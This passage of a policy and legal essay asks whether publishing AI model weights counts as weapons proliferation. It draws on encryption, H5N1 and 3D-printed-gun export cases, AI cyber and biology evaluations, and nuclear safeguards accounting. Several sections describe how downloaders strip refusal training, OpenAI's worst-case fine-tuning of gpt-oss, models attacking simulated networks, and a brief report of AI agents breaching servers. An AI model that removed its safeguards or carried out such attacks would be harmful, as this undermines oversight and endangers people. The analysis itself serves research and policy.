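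The government had argued that it was regulating what the code did, not the ideas in it. Fletcher replied that speech does not lose its protection because it also has a function. But she kept the holding narrow. She wrote that much software is surely not expressive, and the panel took no position on object code, the form that a computer runs. Snuffle was an easy case on this point because it could not encrypt anything until somebody supplied a component that Bernstein had left out.

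The ruling lasted less than five months. Hug (1999), in *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*, withdrew it in September 1999 so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The government then loosened its rules, and the rehearing never took place. In 2003 a trial judge dismissed what was left of the case without deciding whether the rules were constitutional. She dismissed it because Bernstein lacked standing, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, or because the dispute was not ripe, according to Bernstein's website. *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed* (2003) complains that the government escaped a final ruling by relaxing rules whenever a court seemed about to strike them down and by promising not to prosecute.

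A second encryption case produced a more durable holding. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. Commerce told him he could export a printed chapter of his textbook without a licence, but would need one for an electronic version containing the controlled code. In *Junger v. Daley*, Martin (2000) held for another appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, that the First Amendment protects source code. He wrote that a program's function does not remove this protection, but is relevant to whether the government has a good enough reason to regulate. The court sent the case back for a decision under the new rules, so it never ruled on whether the government could require a licence.

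### The bird-flu paper

Ron Fouchier, a virologist at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, led a team that altered the H5N1 bird-flu virus so that it could spread through the air. His announcement of the results at a meeting in Malta set off a debate in the United States that surprised the Dutch government. An export licence seemed to be the only instrument the government had, according to a timeline from UNODA (2021). It told Fouchier to get one before he sent his manuscript to the journal *Science*. He applied under protest, received the licence in April 2012 and published.

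His employer went to court anyway, to argue that scientists do not need such licences. European export rules cover technology related to dangerous pathogens but exempt basic scientific research and information in the public domain. Fouchier argued that he was trying to understand how the virus spreads among mammals and that his methods were well known. In September 2013 a court in Haarlem ruled against him. CIDRAP News' *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings* reports that the judges considered making the virus airborne "a practical goal" that went beyond basic research. They added that exceptions to the rules must be read strictly and that scientists may not decide for themselves whether their work qualifies.

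The Haarlem court came closer than any American court to treating publication as a nonproliferation offence. According to DutchNews' *Publishing research about disease-carrying virus needs export permit* (2013), the judges said that publishing without a permit would have broken European rules on the distribution of biological weapons. Pandora Report's *New developments in legal battle over H5N1 research* (2013) describes the government's worry as "potential proliferation". The H5N1 paper counted as technology under the export rules, even though it contained no virus and a reader would have needed a laboratory and considerable skill to use it. The American publication exemption would have covered it as a manuscript submitted to a journal.

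An appeals court in Amsterdam annulled the judgment in 2015, on 22 June according to UNODA and on 15 July according to The Trench, a website on chemical and biological weapons. According to The Trench, the court found nothing to decide because Fouchier had applied for a licence and received it. The annulment therefore does not show that he was right to say he needed no licence. The government had shown that it was willing to demand one, and a scientist who wanted a court to rule on whether that demand was lawful would have had to publish without permission. Fouchier could have faced up to six years in prison for doing so.

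### Gun files and section 734.7(c)

Defense Distributed, a Texas company, makes computer files that direct a 3D printer or a milling machine to produce guns and gun parts. One set of files prints the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol. Others produce the lower receiver of an AR-15, the only part of the rifle that US federal law treats as a firearm, without the serial number police use to trace it. The company began posting files for free download in 2012. In May 2013 the State Department asked it to take them down, arguing that posting technical data about weapons where foreigners could download it was an export. The company complied, but copies stayed on file-sharing sites.

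Americans could lawfully use the files at home, so the dispute was over sharing them with the rest of the world. The company sued and asked for an order letting it post the files while the case went on, which the Fifth Circuit refused in 2016. Davis (2016), in *Defense Distributed v. United States Department of State*, wrote for the majority that the government's interest in keeping such data from foreigners outweighed, for the time being, the company's interest in its constitutional rights. In a commentary on the ruling, Weinberg highlights the reason that matters most for open weights. A file stays online once it is posted, so a later government victory would have been worthless if the court had allowed posting.

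The majority declined to consider whether the company was likely to win on the merits. Judges who dissented when the Fifth Circuit refused to rehear the case objected that the panel had accepted a bare assertion of national security. They had a point, because a court that skips the merits can leave a restriction in place for years without examining it. The parties later settled, so the case produced no ruling on whether the files were speech or whether posting them was an export.

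The government answered the second question by regulation. In January 2020 it moved many firearms from the State Department's munitions list to the Commerce Department's list. Commerce exempts published software, so the move alone would have exempted any gun file that someone posted online. To prevent this, Commerce added paragraph (c) to section 734.7 of its export regulations, the section that contains the exemption. A court order kept the files under the State Department until 26 May 2021, when the new rule began to apply to them (Federal Register, 2021).

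The current text, in eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, keeps a file under export control if it meets all of these conditions:

- It is software or technology for producing a firearm, or a firearm's frame or receiver, that is on the control list.
- Someone makes it available by posting it on the internet in an electronic format, such as AMF or G-code.
- It is "ready for insertion" into a machine tool, a 3D printer or similar equipment that uses the file to make the frame, receiver or complete firearm.

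Posting a file that makes a complete gun, a frame or a receiver without screening out foreigners requires a licence, because the Bureau of Industry and Security requires authorisation to export these weapons and their technology to any country. An essay on how the Liberator works, a printed drawing of it and a file that makes only a magazine are all exempt.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2020) justified the control on national security and foreign policy grounds. Those grounds could also apply to a good description, so they don't fully explain why the rule covers only machine-ready files. The better explanation is that to use a description, the reader must understand it, have some skill and decide to build the gun, whereas a machine-ready file replaces most of the understanding and skill. Sending the file abroad is a little like sending the part, with the recipient supplying the plastic.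 The narrow wording also makes the rule easier to defend under the First Amendment, because people remain free to discuss and criticise gun designs.

The line between a description and a machine-ready file is somewhat blurred. G-code specifies a machine's movements, but AMF describes only a shape, which other software must convert into movements. A file can therefore be "ready" and still need processing, as long as, it seems, that processing is routine.

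### Which publication model weights resemble

| Publication | Can a machine use it directly? | What can people do with it? | What does a person learn by reading it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb article | No | Debate nuclear secrecy, or save time on a weapon | How the bomb works |
| Encryption source code | After conversion to object code | Keep any message private | The encryption method |
| H5N1 paper | No | Prepare for a pandemic, or try to repeat the work | What the team did and found |
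| Gun files | Yes, with a printer or milling machine | Make one kind of gun or part | The shape of the part |
| Model weights | Yes, with enough hardware and ordinary software | Almost any task involving text or code | Very little |

Weights work most like the gun files. Someone who downloads Llama needs a program to run it, just as someone with an AMF file needs a program to drive the printer, but neither has to understand what is in the file. If "ready for insertion" is the right test for when a publication stops being information and becomes a product, weights meet it, and Commerce could write a similar paragraph for them. Commerce chose to leave published weights uncontrolled in January 2025, but the concept of publication did not require it to.

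The comparison fails because a receiver file has a specific product, a receiver, by which an official can identify it. A general model has no such product, so a rule would have to select models by size or test results. In this respect weights are closer to encryption software, which protects a bank transfer and a terrorist's message in the same way. Any control on encryption software falls mainly on lawful users, which is probably one reason the American rules on encryption did not last in their original form. A model built specifically to design nerve agents is the exception, because its purpose is narrow and a rule modelled on section 734.7(c) would fit it fairly well.

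Of these disputes, the one over Morland's bomb article is the least like a release of model weights. The article was dangerous because a physicist could learn from reading it, whereas a physicist who read a printout of a model's weights would learn nothing about bombs. The danger comes later, when somebody runs the model and it produces an answer, which may well resemble Morland's article. If a model can explain a secret weapon design on request, a prosecutor could argue that publishing its weights discloses the design under the Atomic Energy Act. The developer would reply that nobody can find the design in the file, and that it had no reason to believe the model could produce it. The second argument would fail if the developer's own tests had shown otherwise.

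Warren also thought that selecting and combining scattered facts took skill, and that the result could be dangerous even if some of the pieces were public. Developers sometimes defend a release by saying that the model learned only from public web pages. By Warren's reasoning this defence is incomplete, because a model may put together an answer that no single page contains.

On the whole, weights most resemble a compiled encryption program, which is object code that anyone can run and use for almost any purpose, but that people cannot usefully read. Fletcher declined to rule on this category of code.

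### Whether weights are speech

Whether a release is proliferation does not determine whether the First Amendment protects it, since a constitution can protect an act that helps weapons spread. Any such protection would limit how far the American government could go to stop the release.

The argument for protection starts from the encryption cases. Fletcher noted that cryptographers publish code so that others can compile and test it. Machine-learning researchers publish weights partly for the same reason, so that others can check a paper's claim that a new training method works. Martin compared source code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but which musicians use to communicate. On this view, weights are the most exact statement of a research result, even though they are also useful to people who only want a chatbot. The government also could not say that it was cutting off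 only foreign readers, because a licence requirement for posting online restricts what Americans can publish to one another as well. Fletcher added that a speaker has a First Amendment interest in reaching a foreign audience.

The argument against protecting weights is that both judges relied on people being able to read the code. A programmer writes source code line by line, and another programmer can follow it. A training program sets a model's weights, and nobody reads them in that sense. Researchers can discover something about what parts of a model do, but they do so by experiment. Judge Nelson, dissenting in Bernstein's case, thought that even source code was mainly a tool, because most people who receive it want to use it and have no interest in any message it contains. That was debatable for Snuffle, which did not work on its own, but it is plainly true of most people who download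 an open model.

Another argument is that weights deserve protection because the model's answers are words. This argument is not very convincing when applied to the developer, who did not write the answers and may disagree with them. It is stronger when applied to users, because a government that licensed printing presses would be restricting speech even though a press expresses nothing by itself.

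The most recent appellate ruling is less protective of code. In 2018 New Jersey made it a crime to distribute files for printing guns to people in the state who are not registered or licensed gun manufacturers, and Defense Distributed sued. Krause (2026), in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, held for the Third Circuit that the First Amendment covers some code, but not purely functional code with no actual or intended expressive use. The company lost because its complaint lumped together text documents, design models and machine-ready files without enough facts for the court to tell which were expressive. The company had declined the trial court's invitation to add those facts. The Second Amendment Foundation, a co-plaintiff, says in *SAF Files Petition for Rehearing in New Jersey 3D Printing Lawsuit* (2026) that the dismissal rested largely on technicalities. That is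 mostly fair as to the gun files, on which the court did not rule, but the exclusion of purely functional code is substantive.

Under Krause's approach, a developer would have to show what its release expresses and to whom. A university group that published weights with a paper, so that others could test its claims, would have a reasonable case, while a company that posted weights without documentation would have a weaker one. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) predicts that protection will depend on how "expressive" judges consider the code, which gives developers an incentive to publish research papers with every release.

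A developer that won this argument could still lose the case. Martin wrote that national security can justify restricting code if the government shows that the harm is real and that the restriction would reduce it directly and materially. A licence requirement for releasing a general model would be hard to justify if people could already download an equally capable one from China. A control on a model that designs nerve agents would be much easier to justify, particularly because nobody can recall the weights after release. Fletcher's objections to unlimited discretion and the lack of court review would apply to a vague licensing rule for weights, but a government could meet them with published criteria, short deadlines and a right of appeal.

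Few of these rulings bind a judge deciding a case about weights. Fletcher's opinion was withdrawn and has no force, no appeals court ever ruled on Warren's temporary order, and the Fifth Circuit avoided the merits. Martin's holding on source code and Krause's on functional code still stand, but each binds only the federal courts in its own region. In August 2026 Defense Distributed and Second Amendment Foundation (2026) asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers "communicative computer code without more" or only code with further signs of expression. The justices had not agreed to hear the case when The Firearm Blog's *Defense Distributed Takes New Jersey 3D-Printing Case to Supreme Court* reported the filing. Even a broad ruling for the company might not cover weights, because a court would still have to decide whether numbers that no programmer wrote are communicative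 code.

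## What a person who downloads the weights gains

There is reason to apply nonproliferation law to model weights only if they bring someone closer to a weapon, whether they count as speech or as a product. Downloading a model can give a person up to three things: the file, the ability to run the model without the developer's restrictions, and the ability to cause mass harm. Someone who acquires a working warhead gets the object and its destructive power together, so the treaties can treat possession as the danger. A person who has a model's weights may be unable to run them, or may run the model freely and still be unable to kill anyone with it. Proliferation in the weapons sense concerns the ability to cause mass harm, so the comparison depends on how much the file and its unrestricted use add to that ability.

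### Hardware for a large model and a small one

Getting the file is easy even for the largest open models. Kimi K3's weights became public on 27 July 2026, according to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), an announcement from a project that makes software for running models. The model has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the description that accompanies it. Moonshot released them at 4 bits, or half a byte, each, so they take up 1.4 terabytes and fit on an ordinary external hard drive. A home connection of 100 megabits per second could download them in about 31 hours.

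Running the model is much harder, because the processors need the weights in fast memory. Kimi K3 is a mixture of experts that uses only 104 billion weights for each token. This saves computation but not memory, since the next token may need different weights. An Nvidia server with 1,440 gigabytes of graphics memory, Notebookcheck's example, would have at most 40 gigabytes left for the text being processed and everything else. vLLM's installation guide, *Kimi K3* (2026), recommends two servers with Nvidia H200 processors. If each server has the usual eight processors, with 141 gigabytes each, the two hold about 2.26 terabytes. Even at $25,000 each, the price Solaiman and colleagues assumed for the older H100, sixteen processors would cost $400,000. Moonshot recommends 64 or more processors for a production service, according to the hosting company Northflank (2026), and has not published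 a minimum. A small group working alone would need far fewer than a service with thousands of customers.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of the two models in the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), is at the other end of the range. Its roughly 20 billion weights take up about 10 gigabytes at 4 bits each or 20 gigabytes at 8 bits, so the 4-bit version fits on a good gaming graphics card. It is much weaker than Kimi K3.

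Strong models now exist between these extremes. According to *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report from November, a model with 375 billion weights was the best or second-best open model on most tests of coding and multi-step tasks with software tools. At 4 bits per weight, it would need about 188 gigabytes, less than a seventh of what Kimi K3 needs. Its main weakness was expert-level scientific reasoning, which matters more for weapons than most of the skills it tested well on.

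Few people would buy the hardware when they can rent it. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute estimated that processing 100 million tokens during a simulated cyberattack would cost $46 with GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. But these are the prices of using the developers' own services, and anyone who runs a service can see and block its users. A person who wants to avoid that has to own servers or rent bare ones and load the weights themselves, which takes more money and skill.

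### Use without the developer's restrictions

Escaping the developer's restrictions is easy for anyone who can run the model. Developers of closed models rely heavily on filters that inspect requests and answers, and someone running the weights can leave these out. Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests. But as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues explain in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), enough further training can undo any model's safeguards, so technical defences can only make removing them more laborious.

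Most downloaders wouldn't have to remove a model's refusals themselves. Hugging Face, a popular website for sharing models, lists more than 8,000 models under a search term for those with their refusals removed, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Some models hardly need altering. DeepSeek V4-Pro, for example, refused only occasionally when AISI tested it on hacking tasks.

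The developer also can no longer see what users do. CBS News reports that Anthropic banned and reported accounts that had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. If the same people had run an open model on their own machines, its developer would have had no accounts to inspect or close.

Legitimate users also gain from the lack of restrictions. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, Hugging Face used open-weight models to investigate because closed models had blocked its analysis of the attack as if it were an attack itself. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, argued in a letter that month that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. Anthropic did not sign, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disputed the claim that open weights make safeguards easier to develop. The two sides disagree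 about whether unrestricted use helps attackers or defenders more. The answer probably differs between hacking and biology, but in any case, having an unrestricted model is far from having a weapon.

### OpenAI's attempt to misuse its own model

Before publishing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous someone else could make it. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* how they trained the model to stop refusing requests and then to do as well as possible at biology and hacking. They assumed an attacker with technical skill, good infrastructure and a computing budget of a million dollars or more, but without the means to train such a model from scratch.

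The training reduced refusals of unsafe requests to nearly zero without damaging the model's general abilities. In biology, the altered model scored one point higher than o3, a closed OpenAI model, on one of the company's four tests and lower on the other three. On further tests with the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3. It was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. In hacking, the extra training helped little, and none of the models completed a simulated network attack without hints.

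OpenAI rates a model's biological ability "High" if it would give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. It had judged o3 to be below that level, and it reports that its safety advisers concluded the same about the altered gpt-oss-120b.

These tests are much more informative than counting how often the published version refuses, because they cover what a determined attacker could do to it. Most of the improvement in biology came from removing the refusals and letting the model search the web, so an attacker with far less money than Wallace and colleagues assumed might get a good part of it.

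But the tests mostly used harmless questions as stand-ins for dangerous work, so a high score doesn't show that anyone could do that work. The researchers also had limited training data and used fairly simple tools, so a better-prepared attacker might get more from the model. The results apply to one model from 2025, and newer open models have overtaken it.

OpenAI also gave weight to its conclusion that gpt-oss would add little to what other open models could already do. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in this reasoning. If each developer publishes a model only slightly more dangerous than the last, models can reach the "High" level without any single release looking important. Other developers may not test at all. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel note in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks without presenting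 comparable evaluations.

### Filtering what the model learns

Some researchers accept that users will remove a model's refusals, so they try to limit the dangerous knowledge it learns by filtering its training data. If the filtering worked perfectly, someone who downloaded the model could run it without restrictions and still be no closer to a biological weapon.

Casper and colleagues find mixed evidence on filtering training data. Experiments suggest that filtering out a whole field of science can produce protection that is hard to undo. One method needed less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model, although it also discarded many harmless documents. Filtering has worked less well for niche scientific topics and for general tendencies such as toxicity. It may not work for hacking at all, because defending computer systems requires much of the same knowledge as attacking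 them.

OpenAI's results with gpt-oss were discouraging. The company had filtered out hazardous biological material and roughly halved several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues removed the refusals from gpt-oss and from o4-mini, a closed model trained without that halving, and then compared them. The models did about equally well in biology, so the reduction had no visible effect. But halving the amount of biology is very different from removing it, and Casper and colleagues think success may depend on the details of how a developer filters.

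Filtering also can't stop a user from giving the model the missing documents to read. An expert who knows which documents matter would probably benefit more from this than a novice would. Filtering looks like a promising way to make biological misuse harder, but not yet a reason to treat a capable model as safe to publish.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Estimates of how far open models trail closed ones give some idea of what downloaders can now do. In July 2026 AISI reported that leading open models were 4 to 7 months behind on cyber tasks, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. AISI matched each open model with a closed model that performed about as well and compared their release dates.

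AISI used two kinds of test. One consisted of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, with five attempts at each. The other included a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates that this attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, made its own comparison in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

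| Open model | What the testers measured | Comparable closed model | Approximate lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Simulated network attacks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months | AISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Overall ability | GPT-5.2 | 6 months | CAISI |

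The lag depends on the measure. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that CAISI put DeepSeek V4-Pro about eight months behind overall. On AISI's short cyber tasks, the lag was five months. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other fields from its cyber results, so those results don't show how far open models trail in biology or chemistry.

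A lag in months doesn't measure the difference in ability. GLM-5.2 matched closed models from February 2026, but in April Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had recorded. AISI says it cannot predict from its estimate whether open models will repeat those jumps.

Tests of Kimi K3 show part of what a person gains by downloading the weights. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) jointly evaluated the model in July, partly on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. The leading US models averaged about 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The US models managed to run arbitrary code on the target in an average of 20 of the 41 cases, while Kimi K3 never did.

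On the simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best US models. It completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directed it and gave it initial access. Kimi K3 did not refuse to try. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, reports that every publicly evaluated model scored zero on the company's long attack scenarios at the end of 2025, that closed models began to solve some in early 2026, and that Kimi K3 has now solved some as well.

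In hacking, then, running the model leads fairly directly to the ability to do harm, because the model can carry out much of the attack itself. The amount of harm is uncertain, because the simulated network had no defenders, did not penalize setting off alarms and was built with a route through it. A model that can break into a badly protected small company may not be able to shut down a power grid. The NPT, the biological and chemical weapons conventions and resolution 1540 also do not cover hacking, so the best evidence that open models are dangerous comes from a field outside these instruments.

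### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Biological weapons are covered, but for them a model's answers are only part of what an attacker needs. By the end of 2025, the best models scored up to 60% higher than PhD-level experts on some open-ended biology and chemistry questions, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether that knowledge helps beginners in an actual laboratory.

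Researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly gave 77 of them access to leading AI models as well as the internet, while the other 76 had only the internet. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, both groups worked without human guidance on tasks modelled on the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one common in research. The people who judged the results did not know which group each participant was in.

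Four people with AI access (5.2%) completed the three central tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the internet group, but that difference could be due to chance. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks afterwards and estimated that AI access made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, where a value below 1 means AI access made success less likely. People with AI access also tended to get further through the procedures. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

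These results are good evidence that a mid-2025 model could not turn most beginners into competent virologists. They are weak evidence that AI access made no difference, because so few people in either group finished that the study had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the central tasks. The study also provides little evidence about trained biologists, who can spot a wrong answer and ask better questions. A state weapons programme would employ such people, and a terrorist group might recruit one.

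The participants used closed models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but the companies had switched off the classifiers that screen for dangerous requests, so the participants' access was close to the unrestricted use that a downloader has. By June 2026, open models had probably caught up with the ones in the trial. CAISI rated GLM-5.2 as similar overall to GPT-5.2, which came out in December 2025, after every model the participants used. The trial is therefore a reasonable starting point for estimating what a beginner gained from open weights in 2026, though current models may help more.

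A real attacker would face obstacles that the trial removed. Hong and colleagues supplied a fully equipped laboratory and materials, and they simplified some of the work. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, lists six attributes that determine what an attacker can do: technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. A model can provide some of the knowledge and skill, and it may save time. It doesn't supply a laboratory, the money to equip one or a group that can keep a secret. It also doesn't supply ingredients, which is why Özcan and colleagues want stricter screening of synthetic DNA orders. The physical barrier is higher still for a nuclear weapon, which requires enriched uranium or plutonium.

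On this evidence, downloading a general model gives most people no realistic ability to cause mass harm. The concern is the few people who already have most of what Zhang lists and mainly lack expert advice, because a public release reaches them too.

### Capability that spreads without the weights

A person can also gain much of what a model offers without receiving its weights. In distillation, a "student" model learns from a stronger "teacher." The student has different weights and is often much smaller, but it can pick up a good part of the teacher's ability, particularly in the subjects that the training questions covered.

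If the teacher is closed, its developer can limit or block an account that sends suspiciously many queries. Open weights remove that protection. They also let the distiller see the probability the teacher assigns to every possible next word, which is more informative than the text alone. Open models also serve as students. DeepSeek's 8-billion-parameter model, for example, started as one of Meta's Llama models. Notebookcheck hopes that distilled versions of Kimi K3 will run on consumer PCs, which would lower the hardware barrier, although these versions would be less capable than the original.

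The Decoder suggests that distillation may also explain why Kimi K3 does so much worse at hacking than the leading US models. This is plausible, since a model that refuses to write attacks provides few examples of them for training another model. But the official evaluation did not test this explanation, and the gap could have many other causes.

Capability also spreads when someone trains a comparable model from scratch. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 688 billion weights, built under a South Korean government programme for "sovereign" AI. Its developers used findings that Moonshot's Kimi team published in 2025 to choose part of the design. South Korea thus gained a large model of its own with help from Moonshot's research, but without needing Moonshot's weights.

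Both cases are a problem for a definition of proliferation based on possession. If proliferation means that a new holder gets a copy of particular weights, neither a distilled student nor A.X K2 counts, even if it can do everything the original can. Nuclear nonproliferation law is broader, since Article II of the NPT bans making bombs as well as receiving them.

Under another definition, proliferation occurs when someone new possesses any model with a specified dangerous ability, wherever it came from. This covers distillation and independent training but not latency, the ability to produce a weapon without yet having one. However, somebody would have to specify the ability and test for it, and a model that did not show the ability in testing would not count, even if its developer published the weights. Open release would be one of several causes of proliferation, and a ban on transferring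 weights would not address the others.

Such a ban would still affect some people much more than others. A government that can pay for its own training run would lose time and money if it couldn't download a model, but it could eventually train one. A small group cannot spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training. It could distill a closed model if it avoided detection, but it would need a student model to train, and the cheapest is an open model.

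## Copying, recall and accounting: where the comparison with physical weapons fails

Nonproliferation rules developed around objects that people can weigh, lock away and sometimes take back. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can do any of these things with the file. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025) concludes from differences like these that the nuclear model doesn't suit AI. That may be right as a view about policy, but it doesn't settle whether open release is proliferation, because some of the differences affect only how a government would enforce a ban, and several also apply to pathogens and weapon designs.

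### Counting plutonium and counting files

Copying a weight file takes little storage and bandwidth and leaves the original in place. The copying may still be a transfer, but because nothing goes missing, inspectors' main method of detecting losses does not work.

The method is bookkeeping. The International Atomic Energy Agency, or IAEA, compares the nuclear material a facility should have with what it actually has. The book inventory is the last measured stock, plus everything that has since come in, minus everything that has gone out. The physical inventory is what the facility finds when it measures its stock again. The agency calls the difference "material unaccounted for", or MUF:

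MUF = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock

Inspectors judge how serious a gap is by comparing it with the "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded". For plutonium it is 8 kg. The figure includes material lost during manufacture, so it is not the same as the critical mass, which is the smallest amount that can sustain a chain reaction.

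Suppose a store holds 100 kg of plutonium and has no recorded deliveries or removals. If a thief takes 8 kg, the material unaccounted for (MUF) is (100 + 0 − 0) − 92 = 8 kg. The inspectors know that enough for a bomb is missing, even if they don't know who took it. Suppose instead that a developer holds one weight file and a million people copy it. The developer still has one file, so the MUF is (1 + 0 − 0) − 1 = 0, the same as if nobody had copied it.

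Inspectors could try to count each new copy as an addition, but they would have to find it first. A website's download counter is a poor guide. It can greatly overstate the number of holders, since one company's automated systems can fetch the same file thousands of times, or greatly understate it, since anyone can pass a copy on. In nuclear terms, copying resembles secret production more than theft from a store. The IAEA looks for secret production too, but making plutonium is harder to hide than copying a model onto a disk because it requires a reactor and an extraction plant.

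Nuclear bookkeeping is less exact than the example suggests. When the material is in separate, identifiable items, the MUF should be zero. Plants that handle liquids and powders always show some discrepancy because measurements are imperfect. For plants that extract plutonium from spent fuel, the IAEA expects an uncertainty of about 1%. If such a plant processes 800 kg of plutonium between two stocktakes, the uncertainty is 8 kg, so the loss of enough plutonium for a bomb would be hard to distinguish from measurement error. This is one reason the agency also uses seals and cameras. Better instruments would reduce the uncertainty, but they would not help detect the copying of model weights, because copying changes no quantity that the developer could measure.

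Nuclear inspectors also check that material stays in peaceful use. In *Unleashing AI for Peace*, Pan and Cheng (2025) argue that such checks become impossible when people can run a capable open model on their own hardware, since nobody else can see what they do with it. They conclude that an approach based on nuclear safeguards is no longer sufficient. This seems right for published weights, though a government could still inspect a company that keeps its weights closed.

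### Taking a weapon back

Countries have sometimes reversed the spread of physical weapons, as when Ukraine sent the last Soviet warheads on its territory to Russia in 1996. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there is no way to withdraw all existing copies of open weights. A hosting site can delete the file, which will prevent some new downloads, but people who already have it can keep and share it.

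Flaws in an open model are also hard to fix, because its publisher can only release a new version and hope that people install it, whereas a company that runs a closed model can correct a flaw for all its users at once. Other developers' products may carry the old flaw for years, and someone who finds the flaw useful has good reason to keep the old version.

Publishing a dangerous model would be worse than handing over a warhead in one respect, because the supplier might get the warhead back but nobody can recall published weights. This is a good reason to test a model before release, but not a reason to avoid calling the release proliferation, since a rule against spreading something matters more when the spread can't be undone. Nuclear disarmament is never complete either, which narrows the difference. A country that scraps its bombs still has engineers who know how to build them, so it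 keeps some latency, meaning the capacity to build them again.

### One object for peaceful and hostile use

Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, think nuclear technology is easier to control than AI because civil and military nuclear programmes can be separated. A country can run power reactors on imported fuel without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium. They argue that AI has no such division because a system that helps scientists make new drugs could also help a terrorist make neurotoxins.

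The claim that the two bomb-making processes have no peaceful purpose somewhat overstates the contrast between nuclear weapons and AI models. The IAEA's glossary includes a reactor fuel made with recycled plutonium, and making that fuel requires extracting the plutonium. More accurately, most civil nuclear material would need further processing before it could be used in a bomb. The IAEA estimates that a state with everything else ready would need 7 to 10 days to turn plutonium metal or highly enriched uranium metal into bomb components, but 3 to 12 months if it started with uranium enriched to less than 20%. Those months give inspectors time to notice what is happening.

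Open weights give much less warning than physical weapons do, since a user can privately undo a model's refusals with modest effort. If filtering the training data had kept the model from learning the dangerous material, the model would be more like low-enriched uranium, because the user would have to supply the missing knowledge.

The chemical and biological weapons conventions apply a purpose test to mixed uses, which is hard to apply to a public download. A flat ban like the NPT's would avoid that problem, but it would block far more legitimate uses than a ban on bombs does. The AI Frontiers commentary points out that nuclear power supplies less than 10% of the world's energy, whereas AI has uses in almost every industry. It also compares AI to an increase in physics PhDs, which makes weapons easier to acquire, though no one regulates the degrees like weapons. The comparison is reasonable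 for a general chatbot but much less convincing for a model trained to design nerve agents, which has few other uses.

### How models age

A nuclear bomb from 1945 could still destroy a city. The AI Frontiers commentary argues that having even the crudest nuclear weapon changes a country's position, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with performance. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that the best open models trail closed ones by only several months, so a published model that looks impressive today will probably look ordinary in a year or two.

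Newer models eventually overtake a released one. This matters a great deal to a government that wants to stay ahead of a rival, because the rival gains only a temporary advantage from downloading the model. It matters less for mass harm, which depends on what a model can do rather than where it ranks. If a model can guide a trained biologist through making a dangerous virus in 2026, the same file can do so in 2030, even if it has fallen far down the rankings. Only better defences, such as vaccines or stricter screening of DNA orders, would make it less dangerous.

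A model's danger in hacking is more likely to fade with age, because defenders can use newer models to find and fix the flaws that an older one could exploit. But a neglected hospital network may stay vulnerable to old models for a long time.

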